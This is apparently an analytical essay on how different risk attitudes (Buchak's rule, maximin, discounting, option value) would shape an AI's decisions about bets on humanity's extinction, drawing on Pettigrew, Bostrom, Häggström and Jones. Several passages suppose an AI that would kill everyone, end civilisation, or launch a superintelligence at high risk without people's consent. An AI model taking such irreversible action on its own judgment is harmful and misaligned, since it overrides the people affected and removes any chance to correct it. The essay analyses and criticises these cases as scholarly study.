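Suppose there is an 11% chance that humanity will receive an offer, and the AI must decide in advance whether to accept it. Accepting it would give a 10 in 11 chance that everyone has 80 years and a 1 in 11 chance of extinction, while refusing it would leave everyone with 40 years. If no offer comes, humanity keeps its 40 years in the safe version of the story, but an asteroid kills everyone in the doomed version.

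| Decision | Square-root utility | All years equal, *r*(*p*) = *p*² |
|---|---|---|
| Safe version, refuse | 6.32 | 40 |
| Safe version, accept | 6.52 | 39.6 |
| Doomed version, refuse | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Doomed version, accept | 0.89 | 0.80 |

The AI with square-root utility accepts the offer in both versions. Independence requires every expected utility maximiser to make the same choice in both, because both choices depend on how 0.11 × *u*(40) compares with 0.10 × *u*(80).

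Buchak's agent refuses the bet in the safe version and accepts it in the doomed version, the same pattern Allais found in people's choices about money. In the safe version, accepting gives a 99% chance of at least 40 years and a 10% chance of 80, which the agent values at 40 × 0.99² + 40 × 0.1², or 39.6. Raising humanity's chance of survival from 99% to 100% adds nearly ten times as much to *r* as raising it from 10% to 11%, so the agent will give up much more to remove the last percentage point of risk.

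A review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* notes that philosophers can call such preferences irrational, reject expected utility theory, or redescribe the outcomes so that the theory fits the preferences. Redescriptions usually appeal to regret, since losing after turning down a sure thing might hurt more than losing a bet that was never safe. Regret could explain many choices about money, but it cannot explain refusing the bet in the safe version here, because if humanity goes extinct, no one will be left to feel it.

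### Whether the rule is rational

Buchak's main argument for permitting her rule begins with the claim that an agent needs a strategy for achieving its aims. Its utilities represent those aims, and its probabilities represent its beliefs about how its actions might achieve them. She thinks the agent must also decide how far to secure a decent result and how far to pursue an excellent one, because its utilities and probabilities do not settle this. Expected utility theory requires everyone to use the same strategy, which is to weight each improvement by its probability. Buchak sees no more reason for rationality to require one particular risk function than one particular set of desires.

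The philosopher Richard Pettigrew applies this idea to morality. He argues that utilitarians can tell us which outcomes are best but still need a separate theory of how to pursue them under uncertainty. *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) defends a wide range of attitudes, from extreme risk aversion to extreme risk seeking. Someone offered a choice between two units of utility for certain and an even chance of five may rationally take either.

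Another argument starts from the claim that humanity's future has no defined expected value. *The Unexpected Value of the Future* illustrates the problem with the Pasadena game, which pays 2 with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, 8/3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives 1, −1/2, 1/3 and so on, and adding these terms in different orders can produce any total. A suitable mixture of risk aversion and risk seeking may shrink the extreme payoffs enough to give the game a definite value. The paper does not adopt this solution, because a stronger extension of expected value theory may be able to rank such prospects without risk aversion.

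The obvious objection to Buchak's rule is that it violates Independence. In both versions of the story, the AI's plan makes a difference only if the offer comes, and then it has the same consequences, so the objection is that what would have happened otherwise shouldn't matter. Buchak would answer that the AI is comparing whole prospects, and that refusing guarantees humanity's survival in the safe version but not in the doomed one. Caring about that guarantee is coherent, but it is harder to justify to the people who face the offer when it comes, since their prospects are the same in both versions.

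The answer also makes the AI's choices inconsistent over time. Suppose that in the safe version the AI plans to refuse, and the offer then arrives. The 89% chance of keeping the 40 years without a decision is gone, so the AI now faces a simple bet with a 10 in 11 chance of 80 years, which it values at (10/11)² × 80, or about 66. This is far more than 40, so it abandons its plan and accepts. If it foresees this, it should be willing to give up nearly five months of everyone's life beforehand to make acceptance impossible. An agent that maximises expected utility never has to give anything up to restrain its future choices in this way.

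A designer could tell the AI to keep to its original plans. It would then refuse an offer that it would accept if it came without warning, because of possibilities that the AI already knows did not happen. Critics have also constructed *Dutch books*, sets of bets that an agent finds acceptable one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) responds to critics on this point and on whether her theory accounts for the Allais preferences.

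That second question matters here because the outcomes in an extinction bet are never fully specified. The refusal in the safe version depended on treating 40 years as certain. Suppose instead that the average is equally likely to be 20 or 60 years, and that winning would double it. Refusing then scores 30 and accepting about 30.6, so the AI accepts, even though its expected lifespans and risk function are unchanged. An AI using Buchak's rule would therefore have to consider every serious uncertainty about the future at once, whereas an expected-value maximiser can replace 20 or 60 with 40 and get the same answer.

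### Looking only at the worst outcome

*Maximin*, the extreme case of Buchak's theory, is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is best. It corresponds to a risk function that is 0 for every probability below 1. An AI that follows maximin refuses both the doubling bet and the long-life bet at a 99.9999% chance of survival, as long as refusing guarantees everyone 40 years.

In practice, refusing also carries some risk of extinction, so maximin, like logarithmic utility, gives the AI no reason to prefer a 99% chance of survival to a 1% chance. Buchak can exclude this indifference by requiring *r* to increase whenever the probability does, so that a higher chance of a better outcome always has some value. A function such as *p*¹⁰⁰ meets her requirement and is almost as cautious as maximin, with break-even chances of 99.3% in the doubling bet and 96.5% in the long-life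 bet.

Maximin becomes dangerous if anything can be worse than extinction. Suppose humanity has a one-in-a-trillion chance of a long future in which almost everyone suffers terribly, and is otherwise certain to flourish. An AI following maximin compares only the worst outcomes of its options, which are that suffering if it lets people live and extinction if it painlessly kills everyone. If extinction is less bad, the AI will kill everyone.

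### When survival itself is the gamble

Few people would give an AI a rule that extreme, but much milder risk aversion can lead to the same choice. Suppose survival leads to a future worth +10 with probability 0.6 and one worth −10 with probability 0.4, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is +2, but with *r*(*p*) = *p*² its risk-weighted value is −10 + 0.36 × 20 = −2.8, so the AI prefers extinction.

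If the possible gains and losses are equally large, survival is worth the same as extinction when *r*(*p*) = 1/2. This requires a 50% chance of the good future for an AI that maximises expected value and a 71% chance for one with *r*(*p*) = *p*². Under maximin, the good future must be certain. These thresholds are the same as in the doubling bet, where a higher threshold made the AI less willing to risk extinction, but here a higher threshold makes it more willing to cause extinction.

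Curved utility can lead to the same result. If the utility of a future worth *x* is 1 − exp(−*x*/10), the good future has a utility of 0.63 and the bad one −1.72. The expected utility of survival is then about −0.31, which is again lower than the 0 assigned to extinction. Anyone who thinks a future could be worse than extinction, even if they maximise expected value, has to accept that a high enough chance of such a future would make survival worse than extinction, and risk aversion lowers that threshold.

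In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) turns this into a challenge to *longtermism*, the view that our most urgent priorities are to give humanity a long future and to make that future good. Longtermists usually argue that work on these priorities has a much higher expected value than helping people alive today. Pettigrew accepts their view of which outcomes are good, and asks what follows if they choose under risk by a rule other than maximising expected value.

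He considers a donor who can keep the status quo, give to a fund that reduces the risk of extinction, or give to a foundation that works towards a peaceful end to humanity. He measures value in years of extraordinarily happy human life, and his best and worst futures each contain ten billion people for a billion years.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight with *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
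| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The donation lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000 and raises the other three probabilities in proportion, so both the happy and the miserable future become slightly more likely. Because the happy one is a hundred times as probable, giving to the fund raises expected value by about a billion units. Spending the same money to save a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add about 7,000 years of life.

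The weights in the last column, which follow from Buchak's formula, reverse the conclusion. The happy future's weight falls to less than a three-hundredth of its probability because it is the best outcome, while the miserable future's weight rises by half because it is the worst. The miserable future now has almost five times the weight of the happy one, and the foundation becomes the best choice, followed by the status quo and then the fund. On Pettigrew's figures, the conclusion reverses once the exponent in *r* exceeds about 1.4.

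Someone with an exponent of 1.5 is not unusually risk-averse. Pettigrew explains it with Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. She must choose between a nature reserve where she is sure to see some new species and another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. At this exponent, she would accept a guaranteed 35 instead of the gamble. An AI with the same risk function would take the long-life bet at a 9.3% chance of survival, because the worst outcome of that bet is extinction. It could therefore accept a high risk of extinction for a chance at longer human lives, and also cause extinction to avoid the risk of a miserable future.

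Pettigrew does not urge anyone to fund extinction, and he admits that he does not know what to conclude. He expects many people to decide that something must be wrong with the longtermist's account of value or with consequentialism, the view that we should judge acts by their results. He also argues that decisions for others should give weight to their attitudes to risk, which would extend the result to donors who are not risk-averse themselves. Even without that step, the challenge for an AI's designers is serious, because they would have to choose its risk function.

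### How much depends on the model

Pettigrew finds that his result holds under many changes to the numbers. With an exponent of at least 1.5, the foundation still beats the fund whatever the initial probability of extinction, and whether the donation changes that probability by one in ten million or by one in a hundred. Including animals or digital minds need not help the fund either, since they could suffer in the miserable future and flourish in the happy one.

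Other changes make more difference. If art, science and friendship have value beyond the pleasure they bring, the happy future may be better than the miserable one is bad. With an exponent of 1.5, the fund becomes the better choice once the happy future is worth more than about 2.5 times Pettigrew's figure. With an exponent of 1.6, the threshold is about eight times his figure.

People who think humanity is worth preserving for its own sake can argue that its existence adds value even to the miserable future. Pettigrew replies that humanity matters because of what people can do, such as love one another and create art, and that in the miserable future they never fulfil that potential. Others think we owe it to past generations to continue, and he responds in a similar way that those generations presumably hoped for a future that was good on balance. These replies may not persuade people who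 value the species as such, but they would still have to say how much misery its survival could justify.

The model is especially sensitive to the probability of the miserable future. When Pettigrew published a version of his argument online, one reader doubted that this probability could be as high as one in ten million, because people might kill themselves rather than endure such lives, and rulers with total control would have little reason to keep their subjects miserable. Pettigrew replied that people often go on living when their lives are not worth living, out of hope, attachment to others or instinct. He conceded that the result depends on this probability, but added that a more risk-averse person would favour extinction even if the probability were lower.

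This is true, but his figures leave less room for it than his answer suggests. If the miserable future is a thousand times less likely than he assumes, the exponent has to exceed about 450 before someone prefers extinction. Most of the probability the fund takes from extinction goes to the middling future, and when misery is that unlikely, this modest benefit outweighs the added risk of misery for anyone less risk-averse. A moderately cautious person prefers extinction if the chance of misery is one in ten million, but only someone close to maximin does if it is one in ten billion, and nobody has the evidence to choose between those two numbers.

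The same reader thought the argument counted against Buchak's rule. Philosophers introduced such rules partly to respect the choices of ordinary risk-averse people, yet most of those people would be appalled by a proposal to end the world over a one-in-ten-million chance of dystopia. Pettigrew replied that expected utility theory also has strange results when the future is at stake, such as ranking a tiny increase in humanity's chance of lasting a billion years above saving a million lives now. He also suggested that ordinary people may not be hedonistic utilitarians. The first reply shows that both theories have a problem, but the objection is more damaging to Buchak's, because much of its appeal is that it fits people's intuitions about risk.

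### Making the future better instead

*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, 2024) replied to Pettigrew in the same issue of the philosophy journal *The Monist* as his published paper. It argues that even a very risk-averse person should usually try to make a miserable future less likely without ending humanity. Totalitarianism, factory farming and war are possible causes of such a future, and reducing them would also help people alive today. Whatever one's attitude to risk, a given cut in the probability of a miserable future is better if it raises the probability of a good or middling future than if it raises the probability of extinction.

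If the AI in the small example above could raise the chance of the good future from 60% to 75%, then with *r*(*p*) = *p*² the risk-weighted value of survival would rise from −2.8 to +1.25, and the AI would favour humanity's survival. Pettigrew considers a donor who can improve the future as well as change its probability. In his model, a small improvement reverses the ranking for someone with an exponent of 1.5, but more risk-averse people need a much larger one.

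Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that anyone could hasten extinction without making misery more likely. A voluntary plan would be very unlikely to succeed, because everyone would have to stop having children. The alternatives include catastrophic climate change, nuclear or biological war, and advanced AI, any of which could leave survivors in a worse world.

This is a strong reply to Pettigrew's donor, but a weaker one to an AI that could kill everyone quickly. Such an AI would not need to start a war that might leave survivors. It could still try to improve the future, and even a fairly risk-averse AI should do so if that would make the risk of misery low enough. But an AI that thought the remaining risk too high would prefer extinction, and telling an AI to be more cautious would make that preference more likely.

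Kowalczyk and Venkatesh found a further problem with what Buchak's rule implies about waiting. Suppose that civilisations on Earth and a nearby planet will either both become utopias, with probability 0.7, or both become dystopias, with probability 0.3. A utopia is worth 100 and a dystopia −100. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², letting one planet's civilisation continue scores −2, so an AI following the rule would rather end it. The AI has a 50% chance of being able to reach the other planet and prevent a civilisation there. It can end human civilisation now, or first wait to find out whether it will be able to do so.

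Waiting gives the AI an even chance of preventing another gamble that it considers worse than extinction, and in their example waiting has no downside. Yet ending humanity now scores −2, while waiting scores −15.5. The chance of reaching the other planet adds a middle outcome in which both planets are empty, and this takes more weight from the utopia than from the dystopia, even though both become half as likely. Buchak has defended agents who avoid free information on the ground that it might mislead them, but waiting can't mislead the AI here. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is reason enough to abandon the rule, but it is at least a reason not to leave an irreversible decision to an AI that follows the rule.

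## Bets taken when everyone alive will otherwise die

People who turn down an extinction bet still die, only later. This matters for the largest bet humanity may actually face, which is whether to launch *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Launching it might kill everyone, but it might also lead to medicine that stops ageing.

### Russian roulette or surgery

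Bostrom compares people deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease. Without a bypass operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a risk of death that is small on any one day but keeps adding up. The operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds the patient gains many years in better health. Some critics of AI development have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this comparison is wrong because people who refuse superintelligence are still in danger, while a roulette player can escape the danger by putting the gun down.

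About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book about superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

He is right that an agent should compare a bet with what would happen if it refused. But his answer holds only for people now alive. Ageing will kill them, but it has never threatened the species, and other people will outlive them unless superintelligence kills everyone.

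The patient's choice is also easier than humanity's in a way that comparing life-years doesn't capture. Suppose the patient has six months left and a successful operation would give them 17 and a half years. Many people would accept a high risk of dying in surgery on those terms. Success would multiply the patient's remaining life by 35, exactly as in the long-life bet, so an AI that maximises expected life-years must treat the two choices alike, as must one with constant relative risk aversion. Someone who would accept the operation at a 60% risk of death but refuse the long-life bet at the same risk is following neither rule. Perhaps they think that living long enough to see one's children grow up matters more than any number of later centuries. Or they may object to risking everyone's life at once.

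### The go/no-go model

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately, with a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, with never launching it. His figures assume that people who survive the launch would live much longer, so launching raises life expectancy when *x* is below about 97%.

The general version allows for other lifespans and for changes in how good life is. It uses four more quantities:

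- *m*₀ is the *mortality hazard* without superintelligence, roughly a person's chance of dying in a given year.
- *m*₁ is the same hazard after a successful launch.
- *q*₀ is the quality of a year of life without superintelligence.
- *q*₁ is the quality of a year of life after a successful launch.

Since life expectancy at a constant hazard is 1 divided by that hazard, *m*₀ is 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and *m*₁ is 1/1,400. Never launching is worth *q*₀/*m*₀ quality-adjusted years per person, and launching is worth (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁. Launching has the higher expected value when

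*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) ÷ (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

The next table gives the highest risk of universal death that this condition allows. The 60-year column covers a case Bostrom also considers, in which superintelligence does not affect ageing and adds only 20 years of life.

| Quality of life after launch | 1,400 years after launch | 60 years after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Half as good as now | 94% | None |
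| The same | 97% | 33% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 67% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93% |

An AI using this model would accept a one in three risk of killing everyone to extend each person's remaining life from 40 years to 60. If life after the launch were only half as good, the AI would refuse however small the risk, because 60 such years are worth only 30 of today's.

Bostrom considers 1,400 years a conservative estimate because superintelligence might also prevent many accidents and infections. Ten times as many years would only raise the threshold from 97% to 99.7%. If a successful launch brought only 100 years, the threshold would fall to 60%.

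Bostrom adds that *x* covers only extinction. A *misaligned* superintelligence, one with goals its makers did not intend, might leave some or all people alive. On his assumptions, the highest acceptable probability of building one could therefore be above 97%, and plausibly as high as 100%. But several readers of the paper pointed out that survivors might be worse off than the dead, for instance if an AI or the people who controlled it kept them in permanent servitude. The model leaves this possibility out because it gives every failure a value of zero.

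### Discounting and diminishing returns

The calculation so far counts a year of life in the distant future as much as one that starts today. Bostrom also considers people with a *pure time preference*, who care less about what happens later simply because it is later. He represents this with an annual discount rate. At 3%, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as one today.

If the hazard is *m* and the discount rate is *ρ*, the discounted length of a life is 1/(*m* + *ρ*). At a 3% discount rate, the 40 years without superintelligence count as about 18, and the 1,400 years after a successful launch count as about 33. A successful launch is then worth less than twice as much as refusing, so the acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%.

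Bostrom models diminishing returns with constant relative risk aversion. Health economists estimate that the coefficient γ for length of life is between about 0.15 and 0.35, and he uses 0.26 as a typical value. The table below applies his formulas to a choice between launching immediately and never launching, assuming that quality of life stays the same.

| Discount rate | Highest acceptable risk, γ = 0 | Highest acceptable risk, γ = 0.26 |
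|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 93% |
| 1.5% | 61% | 50% |
| 3% | 44% | 35% |
| 5% | 32% | 25% |

Discounting changes the answer far more than risk aversion does. Bostrom says that even substantial risk aversion does not radically alter the overall picture. This is true for the values of risk aversion he tests, but the highest is only 0.35. We also cannot infer much from the evidence for these values about how people would come to value the thousandth year of a life, because nobody has lived for several centuries.

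Discounting is an odd reason for caution. An AI that discounts at 3% a year gives a year of life a century from now only a twentieth of the weight of a year today. It turns down risky offers of very long lives because it gives little weight to most of the years on offer, and the people who would live those years might disagree with that choice. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the acceptable risk at a 3% rate rises again, to 72% without risk aversion and 61% with it.

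Bostrom mostly uses discounting and risk aversion to find the best date for a launch that can be delayed. In those models, risk aversion makes waiting more attractive. Discounting usually does too, but it can favour an earlier launch if life afterwards would be so much better that people would be impatient for it to begin.

### What Bostrom does and does not claim

Bostrom lists many of the model's limits. He leaves aside future generations and what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He also writes as if someone could set the launch date, although nobody has that much control over it. An attempt to stop AI development might drive it underground or into military programmes, and a temporary pause might become permanent. He concludes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular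 policy prescriptions".

Launching therefore stops raising life expectancy when the risk reaches 97%, but Bostrom does not recommend accepting that risk. He is bolder in his abstract, where he writes that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting, and someone who read only the abstract could easily take this as advice.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström makes a harsher version of this complaint. He thinks Bostrom's statement about leaving future generations for later work lets Bostrom deny recommending anything, while the paper still encourages people to rush ahead. Häggström argues that researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if superintelligence may kill everyone before the later work appears. This is a fair criticism of how Bostrom presented his results, but it doesn't affect his calculations.

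### What living people want

Häggström's other objections apply even if only living people count. Bostrom measures how long and how good people's lives would be, not what they want. Häggström suggests asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He expects almost nobody to say 95%, 20% or even 1%, and most to find the question absurd. He refuses to impose radical life extension on everyone at a 95% risk of killing them, even though one could reply that people are confused about what they really want.

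His prediction about people's answers is a plausible guess. Few people seem to treat very long life as a priority, and governments spend little on research to achieve it, but that may only mean they don't expect the research to succeed.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, which a surgeon must get before operating. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so Häggström asks for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The surgery analogy makes Bostrom's omission more conspicuous, because hardly anyone thinks a surgeon may operate on a conscious, competent patient who refuses, even when the operation would raise the patient's life expectancy.

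Readers of the paper raised a related point, that people want their children to have good lives and many want humanity to carry on after they are dead. Bostrom expects people's concern for others roughly to cancel out, since an old person who would benefit from an early launch may prefer to wait for the sake of a grandchild, while a young person may prefer to hurry for the sake of a parent. This seems reasonable for living relatives, but no opposing wish cancels the wish that humanity should continue, because an early launch can't benefit anyone's dead ancestors.

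People who already exist can want humanity to survive after they die, so even someone who rejects the impersonal view has a reason to count that wish. Suppose each living person values humanity's survival after their death as much as *K* more years of their own life, and that humanity survives if the AI refuses the bet. Refusing is worth 40 + *K* years to each person, and winning is worth 1,400 + *K*.

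| Value of humanity's survival to each person | Break-even survival chance, doubling bet | Break-even survival chance, long-life bet |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 2.9% |
| 10 years of their own life | 56% | 3.5% |
| 40 years | 67% | 5.6% |
| 400 years | 92% | 24% |

A modest attachment to humanity's future is enough reason to refuse the doubling bet at most odds, but it makes little difference when the prize is 1,400 years. To refuse the long-life bet at a 1% risk of extinction, as Häggström expects people to do, each person would have to value humanity's survival as much as about 135,000 years of their own life. More likely, people who would refuse at 1% value the extra centuries at much less than their full length, or do not believe that anyone could deliver them.

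### Killing most people to help the rest

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies in a launch. One reader used this to construct a different offer, in which a launch would certainly kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and everyone else would live for 1,400 years. In the go/no-go model, this offer is equivalent to Bostrom's bet with a 97% chance that everyone dies, yet almost everyone would call it mass murder. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think Bostrom's bet is worse, because in the new offer 240 million people survive and can have descendants.

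A defender of the model can answer that killing people by lottery may be wrong for reasons that don't apply to allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected results are identical, and that the lottery also leads to extremely unequal outcomes. Both differences are real, but the first does little to justify the bet when an AI decides for everyone. An AI that launches a system it believes has a 97% chance of killing everyone is doing much more than allowing a technology to develop.

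### Now or never

The go/no-go model also makes refusal look worse than it is, because people who refuse today can change their minds. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a ban with no time limit, but Bostrom notes that they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. They suggest that genetically engineered geniuses could help humanity build it safely.

People might also gain long lives without the launch. Readers of the paper suggested medicine developed with narrower AI systems, and preserving the brains of the dead in the hope that someone can later revive them. If people now alive have a 25% chance of reaching 1,400 years without the launch, refusing gives an expected 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 1,400 = 380 years. The highest acceptable risk then falls from 97% to 73%. If the chance is 50%, the highest acceptable risk falls to 49%.

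Bostrom accepts the principle. He writes that even the prospect of effective anti-ageing treatments could justify postponing the launch for decades. He considers such treatments more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away, but he does not estimate how likely they are. The surgery analogy needs that estimate, since a patient deciding on a dangerous operation would first want to know whether drugs might work.

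### When future generations count

Even if ageing has no other cure, the person-affecting view has consequences that many people would find hard to accept. If people have 40 years left to live, it would justify a 50% risk of extinction in return for about 35 more years each and a life about 7% better, because a 50% chance of 75 slightly better years is worth as much as the 40 they already have. Any earlier generation could have reasoned the same way. If people in 1800 had taken such a bet and lost, nobody born since would have lived, and the calculation would have given this no weight.

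Someone can hold a person-affecting view without being selfish. They may care about every living person equally and think that nobody is harmed by never coming into existence. Defenders of Bostrom's approach add that voters and governments spend far more on people alive today than on those who may live in the distant future. That is true, but someone can care less about future people and still care a great deal about whether there are any.

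Bostrom's earlier work shows how far apart the two views are. Häggström quotes a 2013 paper in which Bostrom counted future generations and claimed that reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the same reduction saves 80 lives on average. The reduction is therefore more than a million times as valuable on the impersonal view.

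On this view, the deaths of everyone now alive don't make refusing to launch superintelligence a disaster, as long as other people come after them. Refusing is dangerous only if humanity may go extinct without the launch. Bostrom thinks this danger is real and likely to grow as other powerful technologies appear, and that superintelligence could help prevent wars and stop new bioweapons.

Suppose humanity has a chance *s* of surviving in the long run if it refuses the long-life bet, and is certain to survive if it takes the bet and wins. The next table gives the break-even survival chance for an AI that maximises expected life-years, first using the invented figure of 10,000 future years per living person from earlier, and then using a million.

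| Humanity's long-run chance if it refuses (*s*) | 10,000 future years per living person | 1 million future years per living person |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 79% | 90% |
| 50% | 44% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% | 10% |

As the assumed size of humanity's future grows, the break-even chance approaches *s*. The 1,360 years that each living person could gain then hardly affect the decision, and the AI should accept only if the bet gives humanity a better chance of lasting than refusing does. So even on the impersonal view, an AI could accept a 50% risk of extinction if it thought humanity's chance of lasting without the launch was below 50%. But it would need evidence about other threats to the species, and the 170,000 deaths a day are not such evidence.

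### Jones on growth and survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones studied a similar choice in which the main prize is wealth. In his first model, an advanced AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, five times the long-run rate in the United States, but each year of use carries a small risk of ending the world. A planner chooses how many years to use the AI in order to maximise total expected welfare. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that the survivors keep the new level of consumption for ever.

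The planner's decision depends on how much a year of life is worth. Jones puts this at about $250,000 for an average American, or about six times the $40,000 or so that person consumes in a year. If another year of AI use has a 1% risk of ending the world, the expected loss is equivalent to 6% of consumption and the gain is 10%, so the planner continues. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and they would pay more to stay alive. The planner stops once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

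How soon this happens depends on γ. In Jones's paper, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, so it is not comparable with Bostrom's 0.26, which applies to years of life. Jones sets the utility of being dead to zero and adds a constant to the utility of living so that being alive is better. This keeps extinction from being infinitely bad even when γ is 1 or more, and it gives utility a ceiling when γ is greater than 1.

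| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, the planner accepts a one-in-three risk of extinction to make everyone 55 times richer. For comparison, income per person in the United States has risen about 18-fold since 1870. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, a year of use is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption. That is more than the 10% gain, so the planner never starts. Jones says he made up both risk figures, so the model is more useful for showing what the answer depends on than for finding the answer.

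### Adding longer lives to the model

Jones's second model has a one-time risk of extinction when people first use the AI. If they survive, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, an extreme version of what economists call a *singularity*. The AI may also cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. This table gives the highest risk of extinction that the planner would accept.

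| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At γ = 3, even infinite consumption does not justify a 3% risk, because utility has a ceiling and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. Halving the death rate justifies about ten times as much risk. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are measured in the same units, so the falling value of extra consumption does not affect the comparison.

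Most of that extra risk comes from the lower death rate. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, in addition to the death rate. If every year of life were equally good, a life with a 1% death rate would count as 1/0.02, or 50 discounted years, and a life with a 0.5% death rate as 1/0.015, or about 67. That increase would justify a risk of extinction of up to 25%, whatever happens to consumption.

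Jones's results look much more cautious than Bostrom's, mainly because the lives on offer are shorter. If we use Bostrom's two death rates in this calculation and keep the 1% discount rate, the acceptable risk is 69%. So a planner that would risk almost nothing to make people richer would risk a great deal to let them live for 1,400 years. Jones's model limits how good a year can be, but apart from discounting, it doesn't treat the thousandth year of a life as worth less than the fortieth.

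He acknowledges that his planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would disagree, and he says taking their view into account could lower the acceptable risks. He also leaves out spending on safety, and including it might make waiting the best choice. Tom Houlden's extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), examines pauses. After Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025, the extension recommends a pause in some cases.

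Jones's most surprising result is that giving more weight to the future can make a planner accept much more risk. If the AI only makes people richer, a lower discount rate makes the planner more cautious, and at γ = 3 the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 2.6% to 0.9%. If the AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 27% to 91%. Future generations would live longer too, so with the same birth rate more people would be alive at any time, and a planner who counts all of them has far more to gain if the bet succeeds.

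This apparent argument for gambling on behalf of future generations depends on the assumption that, without the AI, people will go on dying at the higher rate for ever. Suppose instead that humanity could reach the lower death rate 50 years later without risking extinction. If we keep Jones's low discount rate and treat all years of life as equally good, the acceptable risk drops from 91% to about 22%.

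## Irreversibility and the value of waiting

An AI that refuses a bet on humanity's survival can often accept it later, but if it accepts and loses, humanity has no further choices. Economists who study land use deal with a milder version of this asymmetry. A government can leave a valley wild and still dam it later, but it cannot restore the original valley after damming it. Leaving the valley wild therefore has *option value*, the gain from keeping a choice open until one knows more.

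### What waiting adds

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced this idea, and Claude Henry published a related analysis the same year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates it as a choice over two periods. A planner can develop a piece of land now, develop it later or leave it wild, and development is permanent. In the second period the land will be worth *D* if developed and *W* if wild. Nobody knows these values yet, but the planner will learn them before the second period begins.

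A planner who develops now gets *D*, however low it turns out to be. A planner who waits gets whichever is higher, so the expected value of the second period is E[max(*D*, *W*)], where E stands for "the expected value of". If the planner instead makes both decisions today, using only averages, the second period is worth max(E[*D*], E[*W*]). Option value is the difference:

E[max(*D*, *W*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*W*]).

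The value of learning the facts before deciding is never negative, because a planner can ignore them and make the choice they would have made anyway. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, simply used the averages.

A correct calculation of expected value over time already includes option value, so an AI should not add it again. A one-off comparison between accepting now and refusing for ever, like Bostrom's go/no-go model, leaves it out. According to the OECD, option value depends on uncertainty, an irreversible choice and an opportunity to learn more. It does not depend on risk aversion, since the formula works as well with money or life-years as with utility.

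### Learning the odds before betting

Suppose the AI does not know how dangerous the doubling bet is. The chance of surviving is either 90% or 30%, and the AI considers these equally likely. If it waits, it will find out which is true.

| Choice | Expected years per person | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| Accept now | 48 | 60% |
| Refuse for good | 40 | 100% |
| Wait, then choose | 56 | 95% |

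Accepting now gives an average survival chance of 60%, which is worth 48 expected years (60% of 80). An AI that waits will accept if the chance turns out to be 90%, for 72 expected years, and refuse if it turns out to be 30%, for 40. The average is 56. Waiting is therefore right if it loses less than eight years per person, and it also cuts the risk of extinction from 40% to 5%.

Eight years per person is enough to justify a long wait. Suppose people die at a steady rate of 2.5% a year, which leaves them 40 more years on average, and those who die during the wait miss the bet. The AI could then wait almost 28 years for the answer and still do better than if it had accepted the bet immediately.

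Economists use "option value" for two slightly different quantities. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that the Arrow-Fisher-Henry concept measures the value of learning. A concept that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed for business investment measures the net gain from waiting. If the information is worth eight years to each person, but waiting loses them three, the first value is eight years and the second is five.

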